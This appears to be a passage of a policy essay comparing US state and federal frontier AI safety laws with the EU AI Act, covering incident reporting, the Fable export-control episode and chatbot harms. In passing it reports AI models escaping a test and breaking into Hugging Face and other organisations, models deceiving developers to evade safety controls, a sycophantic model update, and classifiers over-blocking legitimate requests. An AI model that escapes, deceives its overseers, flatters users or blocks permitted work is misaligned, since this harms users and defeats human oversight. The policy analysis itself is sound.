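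Some dangers also arise before a model has a deployer or customer. MIRI noted that a model could misbehave during training or internal testing, for instance by copying its own weights to a less secure location. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped from a test, so a law covering only deployers or users would not have applied.

But companies other than AI developers can also prevent catastrophes. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence, and a bank can fix flaws in its software before anyone exploits them. A single developer's precautions achieve little if other companies' models can give attackers the same help. They achieve even less once the developer has published its model's weights. MIRI warned that anyone with the weights can quickly and cheaply remove a model's safety training.

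The argument for a separate framework is strongest for theft of model weights, loss of control during internal use, and the decision to publish weights, because the developer is usually the only one able to act in time. With weapons and cyberattacks, the developer can act earlier than most, but several other organisations could also help. Catastrophic risks are also not unique in depending on the developer, since some advocates argue that child safety requires changes in training too.

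### A burden on few companies

The compute and revenue thresholds keep the number of companies with heavy duties small, and most of those companies already did much of what the laws require. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies for managing extreme risks in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than a dozen companies have published similar policies since signing voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. For these companies, SB 53 mainly made existing commitments legally enforceable.

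However, safety measures may also burden customers. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one would get through. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. SB 53 requires neither measure, but a stricter law might lead every developer to take similar steps.

Stricter rules could also protect the companies already at the frontier. Under the senators' plan, a newcomer would have had to get a licence before selling anything, while its established rivals already had customers and compliance staff. The senators recognised this danger and asked that the requirements not keep new companies out. SB 53 avoids most of the problem by requiring companies to disclose information rather than get a licence.

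A small burden is a reason not to object to a law, but it doesn't show that the law prevents any harm. The burden may also spread to more companies as more models pass the compute threshold.

### A gap in existing law

Criminal law punishes people who make biological weapons or break into computers, but it doesn't generally require the maker of a general-purpose tool to test whether the tool could help them. Harm-specific AI laws don't require such testing either. The four senators cited 2023 testimony that the federal government might lack the authority to respond adequately to extreme risks from frontier models.

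In June 2026 the Trump administration showed that it could act without a new law, but also that existing law was badly suited to the purpose. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic would have needed a licence to give access even to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained that the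 letter gave no details of the security concern (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

Anthropic later tested the report's method on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Still, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

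On June 26, the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and more help in testing them.

The legal basis for the order was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer, not the weights or source code, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

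The government could have countered that access might amount to a transfer of technology, because foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own. But the rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the department withdrew it.

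*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that even if the export controls directive to Anthropic was justified, it was a serious problem that officials had to improvise using powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company. Skeptics of new law could point out that the government got what it wanted within hours, but Bullock's objection is to how it did so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, one-off private orders may be the only option the Commerce Department has. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

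The episode therefore only partly supports the claim about a gap. The government could stop a release, but it had no legal standard for deciding when to do so and no obligation to explain its decision, and the company had no quick way to challenge it. Existing law also gave the government no general right to learn about dangerous capabilities in advance. An executive order of June 2 had set up a programme to test models for hacking skills before release, but participation was voluntary.

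### Evidence held by developers

Before a developer releases a model, it may be the only organisation that knows what the model can do. It has the safety test results and the records of how the model behaved inside the company. Some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how well a model explained how to produce a pathogen could help someone produce it.

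Shavell's first factor complicates this claim. If companies understand a risk better than the authorities do, liability has an advantage, because a company can choose its own precautions instead of following a regulator's poorly informed rules. Weil uses this point to argue that government agencies know less about frontier AI than the laboratories do, so some of their rules would be too strict and others too lax. A jury, by contrast, decides after an accident has revealed something about how dangerous the system was.

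This is a good argument against letting a regulator dictate technical methods, but not against requiring disclosure. If companies must describe their tests and report their incidents, the authorities can learn without first having to know which methods are right, and future courts will have better evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates of extreme AI risks are mostly qualitative, because there are few past accidents from which to calculate probabilities. It also describes "risk creep", in which every new model can look acceptable while the overall risk keeps rising, because each developer measures only the risk its model adds to what is already available. Anthropic compared Fable with other available models in this way in June. The comparison was a reasonable response to one report, but if all developers adopted it as their standard, they would use each release to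 justify the next.

### Regulating uses and building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the case for controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that policy should focus on how people use it and on making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model causes it.

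One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main arguments is that a model often can't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email to a company's employees may be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal their passwords, and the text can be the same in both cases. An email filter or a well-secured login system is better able to stop the theft. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restrictions on access to powerful models will fail as the cost of building them falls, and that if the restrictions worked for a time, they would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared.

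On this view, the best protections against biological attacks include disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders. The best protection against hacking is to find and fix software flaws quickly, with the help of AI. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, or who use a foreign model that no American law covers.

Events in 2026 support part of this argument. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, restricting Fable did little to protect the public, because attackers could have used several other models to find the same flaws. Fable's classifiers also blocked many legitimate requests, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for vulnerabilities and the classifiers had trouble telling them apart.

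Yet evidence from the same year makes it harder to rely on resilience alone. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. A flaw that a model finds in an afternoon may take a hospital or water company months to fix across all its equipment. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, attackers may have the advantage for much of that time.

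Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted organisations doing defensive work and withheld it from the public. This improves resilience in the way Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but it was possible only because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, defenders would have had no head start. Controlling frontier models and strengthening society's defences therefore work better together than either alone, at least while a dangerous capability is confined to a few models.

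Regulating how models are used also depends on having a user to regulate. The Hugging Face break-in resulted from a test run by the developer's own staff, who had not asked for that attack. A rule about internal security and testing addresses this case better than a rule about misuse.

The two camps disagree more about licensing than about the existing state laws. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems, and SB 53 consists largely of such requirements. The senators' plan to license models before release is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

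### How these claims became legal duties

The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework usually specifies dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon. If tests show that a model has one of these capabilities, the company must add safeguards, and it may have to delay release or stop training until they are adequate.

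SB 53 lets each developer choose the capabilities and safeguards its framework covers, but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. This is a compromise between liability and detailed regulation. The developer writes the rules because it knows more about its models than the state does, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The framework must also cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, because harm may occur before release.

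When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why. This addresses the concern about sensitive evidence, although the public can't check whether a particular omission was necessary.

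Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline fits the argument for prevention better than the 15-day one, because a thief could make many copies of stolen weights within 15 days.

California's definition of an incident is a more serious weakness than its deadline. Theft of weights or loss of control generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone gets hurt may therefore have nothing to report, even though a warning would be most useful then. The near misses that Weil wants courts to learn from could also go unreported. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows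 that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Illinois also requires outside audits, as MIRI had recommended to the senators. Bullock warns that the audits may not work well because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors could compete for business by being lenient, and the law doesn't explicitly authorise the state to write more detailed rules for them.

The FRONTIER Act would add duties as developers become larger. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

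| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing safety assessments |

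The yearly audit checks whether a company complied with the rules, while the outside organisation in the top tier judges whether the company's safety measures are good enough. Under the bill, the measures must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In principle, this test addresses Shavell's concern about companies that follow every safety rule but carry on an activity that isn't worth the danger. But an assessor would have to weigh benefits such as new medicines against a very uncertain chance of mass death, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

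An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court.

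Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it thought Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the department would have struggled to show that Fable made a material difference. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still try to use export controls on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

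The penalties differ greatly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It would also make wilful disobedience of such an order a crime.

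A single $1 million penalty is about one-millionth of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. That is too small to deter such a rich company unless it also fears the publicity or commits many violations. This differs from the judgment-proof problem, in which a company is too poor for a large liability to deter it. Daily penalties would be a stronger deterrent, because a company could no longer treat a long delay as a single modest expense.

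### Compliance with SB 53 so far

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and public evidence about compliance is still limited. The Frontier Model Forum's members all had frameworks before then, but having a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. Bullock, writing about five months after the law took effect, considered xAI compliant even though its framework described its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. He saw no realistic way for California to make the company match the detail in its competitors' frameworks.

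The law may even encourage developers to make vague promises. A developer can be penalized for breaking a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but it is much harder to prove that it broke a promise to take appropriate measures. New York's regulator has some power to write more detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could supervise frontier developers as thoroughly as the federal Commerce Department could. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for frameworks.

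Outsiders can read a company's framework and its reports on new models, but they can't see the summaries of internal risk that it sends to the state. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of reported incidents, without identifying the companies. Those summaries should give the first indication of how often developers report incidents, though not of how many go unreported.

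## Laws that cover both kinds of harm in one act

The European Union regulates both kinds of harm through one law, the AI Act, which sets different duties for a nudification app, a program that sorts job applications and a frontier model. Its aims, listed in Article 1, are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, while supporting innovation. South Korea has a similar law, and a US senator has proposed a bill that would cover both kinds of harm.

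### The layers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between models, such as GPT-5, and systems, such as ChatGPT. Its bans, high-risk rules and transparency duties apply to systems, while its remaining duties apply to general-purpose models, a category similar to "foundation models" in California law.

**Banned practices.** The Act bans some AI systems outright, including those that infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, and those that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that exploited children's immaturity could fall under the second ban.

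**High-risk uses.** Companies that sell AI systems for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or running a power supply must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties depend on the use, so they apply even to a tiny model that ranks job applicants.

The Act's transparency rules require a chatbot to identify itself as AI unless this is obvious, and require the maker of a generator to mark its output in a form software can detect. A business or public body that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Deepfakes under the Act can depict objects, places and events as well as people, so a fake video of a flooded city counts. For satire and art, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough, which avoids the problem that led a court to strike down California's AB 2839.

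Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built each model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free licence are exempt from some of these requirements.

Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The European Commission can also add a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, whereas SB 53 has no provision for adding models below its compute threshold.

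| Layer | What determines the scope | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | The practice | February 2025; December 2, 2026 for two new bans |
| High-risk uses | The use | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency | Contact with people, or synthetic content | August 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model's generality | August 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 |
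| Systemic risk | The model's capabilities | August 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 |

Several layers can apply to one product. Suppose a software company builds a credit-scoring service on a frontier model and sells it to a bank. The model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models and systemic risk. The software company has the high-risk duties from December 2027, and the bank must supervise the service while using it. Under SB 53, only the developer would have duties.

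### What counts as systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
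- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for instance through the products that other companies build on the model.

Unlike the US state laws, which count only casualties and property damage, the European definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of victims, no single-incident requirement and no list of causes. If most recruitment software in Europe ran on one frontier model that marked down women, SB 53 would not apply, because there would be no deaths or property damage. The European definition could cover it, because the harm affects fundamental rights and spreads through many companies' products. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act mentions major accidents, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

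The condition about high-impact capabilities excludes more than the recital suggests. Small image generators can make convincing sexual deepfakes, so it is hard to call that risk specific to the most advanced models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles. It is therefore unsettled whether large numbers of deepfakes from a frontier developer's own tool would count.

A definition this broad also gives developers little guidance. A company can estimate whether an attack might injure 51 people, but it has no obvious way to measure a significant effect on society as a whole.

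### How the Code of Practice narrows the definition

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to turn these duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models have systemic risk.

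CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the safety chapter's process. A developer identifies risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards until they are. It must always assess four of them:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
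- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The first three resemble the causes listed in SB 53, but SB 53 has no equivalent of harmful manipulation. A European developer therefore has to consider whether its model could sway an election, which experiments on AI persuasion have made more plausible. A single faked recording of a candidate would be too small to count as this kind of risk.

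Developers also have to look for other systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), they compile a list using information from outside the model, then analyse the nature and sources of each risk. The sources include the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what its tools and access allow it to do. Any risk found to be systemic goes through the same assessment as the four compulsory ones.

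The developer makes that judgement itself. If it decides that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, it only has to assess the four compulsory risks, unless the Commission challenges the decision. In practice, the broad definition may therefore narrow to roughly California's list plus manipulation.

The Code's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than California's. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. California generally doesn't require developers to report a theft that injures nobody.

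The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). It is still not on the list, but the Act applies to it anyway.

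### New bans and later deadlines

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, generators on sale before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to start marking their output.

The package also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the ban on intimate images to the scandal over Grok's image tool. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

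The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans companies from selling systems whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also bans them from selling general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification. A company with good filters therefore has a defence that Minnesota's law does not offer. The ban also permits images made with the person's explicit consent, so a virtual fitting room faces less legal risk than it does in Minnesota.

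The ban on using these systems has a large gap because it applies only to "deployers", a term the Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home does not break the AI Act, though the company that supplied the app may have. Punishing the teenager is left to national criminal law.

Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to manage systemic risk is €15 million or 3 percent. A company can therefore face a larger fine for selling a nudification app than for neglecting the risk that its model helps someone make a pathogen.

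### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk.

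Its first hard case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

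In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU can withdraw or even recall models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By December 6, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

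The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could reply that the failure lay in how the companies assessed risk, and that the recital describes systemic risks as arising throughout a model's life. The defence would also be weaker for any model already on the market. If it succeeds, the EU's much broader law will not cover a danger that SB 53 at least partly addresses by requiring California's largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

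### South Korea and the Blackburn bill

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it combines rules for "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and lending with labels for deepfakes and other generated content. It also requires developers of the most compute-intensive systems to assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives and to monitor safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold for those duties at 10^26 operations, the same figure used in the United States. The Act bans no practices, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government promised companies at least a year without fines, so there is little evidence about enforcement.

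In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Loring (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, described the bill in January 2026, before Blackburn had formally introduced it. It would require developers of frontier systems to have protocols for catastrophic risk, report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security and take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. All AI developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The bill would also require online platforms to protect users under 17, require audits of high-risk systems for bias, including political bias, and let people sue over the use of their data or copyrighted work in training.

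The EU Act relies mainly on regulators, while Blackburn's bill would rely heavily on lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty to users, and the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue over defective AI products. Two more departments would handle catastrophic risk, so no single regulator would oversee all the harms the bill covers.

The bill's breadth also drew opponents with different objections. Loring reports that technology industry advocates feared regulatory overreach, while progressive groups objected to the loss of state consumer protections.

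### Weighing one act against several

A combined act still needs separate tests for separate harms. The EU identifies systemic risk by a model's capability, with compute as a rough proxy, high-risk systems by how they are used, and banned practices by the practice itself. Combined and separate laws therefore differ mainly in how completely their rules fit together, who enforces them, and how easily legislators can pass and change them. The evidence on these differences comes mostly from the texts and early histories of a few laws, which also differ in many other ways.

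Europe's layered rules cover some cases that separate American laws don't. SB 53 leaves out industrial accidents caused by an AI model's mistake, but Europe's high-risk rules will cover safety systems in sectors such as gas supply from December 2027.

But the EU Act had no explicit ban on nudification tools until the Grok scandal, and it still has nothing like SB 243's suicide protocol or its reminders to take a break. The EU also relies on separate laws, including a 2024 directive that requires member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes. Another measure, the EU KIDS Act, is in preparation, according to Uuk's newsletter. Having one large statute has left the EU with fewer gaps, but it still needs harm-specific laws.

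The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can now examine both the model and the app behind a product like ChatGPT. If it investigated a harmful image made with Grok, it could examine the model's training, the tool's filters and the platform that spread the image. No single American regulator has clear authority to examine all three.

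A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on a rented model is usually the responsibility of national authorities instead. Those authorities were slow to organise. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August. The AI Office also depends on companies for complete information. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

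The AI Act became law more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, while SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature. This comparison overstates how much faster separate laws pass, since SB 53 covers far less and one state can move faster than 27 countries. Separate bills can also fail, as SB 1047 and the 2024 Senate bill on extreme risks did. The constitutions of California, Illinois and some other states give legislatures another reason to keep bills narrow, because they limit each bill to one subject. Courts interpret that rule loosely, but a bill covering pathogens, deepfakes and copyright might still be challenged under it.

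A single act can be amended quickly when enough people want something from it. The EU's institutions agreed on the Omnibus about five months after the Commission proposed it (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Businesses got later deadlines and critics of Grok got a ban on nudification apps, so combining the subjects may have helped the package pass. But the same law also delayed protections against biased hiring and lending software by more than a year. With separate statutes, legislators could have voted for the ban alone.

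Separate laws limit the damage when a court strikes one down. A court struck down California's AB 2839 without affecting SB 53. A combined act can get most of the same protection from a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court invalidates one part.

Staff and expertise may matter more than the number of statutes. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. The chapter *The European Union's AI Act* argues that many of the Act's main provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to companies without adequate oversight. In a November 2026 open letter described by Uuk, signatories including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' figures on compute and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what companies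 declare about themselves. California's SB 53, a much narrower law, has the same problem.

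## Harms that are hard to classify

Whether the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois cover a harm depends on how much a frontier model contributed to it, how large it was, whether it came from a single incident, and what caused it. Each harm below fails at least one of these tests, although some are very large and others involve the most powerful models.

| Harm | Frontier model? | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed cause? |
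|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Sometimes | Possibly, in total | No | No |
| Sexual images from Grok | Unclear | Doubtful | No | No |
| Election errors and mass persuasion | Often | No | Doubtful | No |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Rarely | Possibly, in total | No | Rarely |
| Break-ins during safety tests | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outbreak designed with a small biology model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

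### Suicides linked to chatbots

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The Florida Attorney General (2026) had filed a similar complaint on June 1. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from confiding in their parents or friends.

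Iowa's attorney general also cites earlier suits by parents. One family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and another alleges that it told their teenage son a fatal combination of drugs was safe (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). An advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, has helped bring 16 suits against OpenAI, four of them filed on the same day as the states' suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

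Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of them, killed himself. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), so later claimants may struggle to collect damages.

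Nobody has a reliable count of deaths to which chatbots contributed, but the number of people at risk is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT made things worse, and it may often have helped. But if ChatGPT contributed to the death of one in a million of those people each week, it would contribute to more than 50 deaths in a year.

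Those deaths would still fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because each follows from separate conversations with a different person. They also don't result from any of the causes the definition lists. Deliberately encouraging or helping someone to commit suicide is a felony in California, but it is a different offence from murder, and SB 53 doesn't list it.

A lawyer could argue that harm spread across many conversations is a "single incident" if it stems from one company decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. If a version like that contributed to 60 deaths, releasing it would resemble a drug company shipping one contaminated batch. This is a fair reading of the term, and it matches how the harm happens better than treating each conversation as a separate incident. It wouldn't change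 the result, though, because the deaths would still lack a listed cause.

Leaving these deaths out of frontier safety laws seems right. Rules about pathogens and stolen weights would do little for a suicidal teenager, and many of the models involved may be too small for those laws to cover. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no estimate above 10^26 operations for any OpenAI model, and Character.AI probably never trained a model near that size. The deaths are scattered but still serious, and other laws can take account of the pattern. Iowa's consumer protection law, for example, lets the state's attorney general sue on behalf of all the Iowans a company has harmed.

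The states' suits combine the two kinds of harm. They cite the Hugging Face break-in alongside the harm to children, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Xinhua reports that some of the states also want to stop the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values. The states' main theory, that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't, applies equally to a suicide and to an AI agent that hacks a company.

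### Sexual images from a frontier developer's tool

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on January 12, 2026. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later and then ordered the company to stop. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Meanwhile, X restricted the image tool to paying users and then promised to stop it from putting real people in revealing clothes.

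It is unclear whether a frontier model made the images. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above the compute threshold, but a chatbot often interprets a request and passes it to a separate image generator, which would probably be well below the threshold. If that happened here, the frontier model contributed to the images without generating them, so the exclusion for other software might not protect xAI.

The size of the harm is also debatable. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "serious injury". California's rule on reporting a loss of control refers to "bodily injury", which suggests legislators may have meant something wider by "serious injury", perhaps including severe psychological harm. If so, more than 50 of the people in those images could easily have suffered serious injury. But every image was a separate act, and making sexual images is not a listed cause.

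The frontier safety laws therefore don't apply, even though xAI was better placed than anyone to stop the images and could do so by changing its own product. This gap is less serious because harm-specific laws can also impose duties on developers. The EU's new ban on image tools without reasonable safeguards does this without a compute threshold.

American law was less prepared. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule took effect four months after the episode. The Act's criminal provision covers people who knowingly publish an intimate image, but Grok's own account posted the pictures, so a prosecutor would first have to decide whether the publisher was the user who asked for them or the company.

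### Elections and mass persuasion

AI can affect an election without deepfakes, by giving voters wrong information about how to vote. Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. In October, 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

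A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline could keep many people from voting, but neither kind of law fits this problem. Nobody dies or loses property, so the error doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. Election deepfake laws typically cover fabricated media and require some degree of knowledge or intent, so they generally wouldn't cover an outdated deadline given by mistake. A company can correct such an error in a day once somebody finds it, so regular public testing like the nonprofit's seems more useful than either kind of law.

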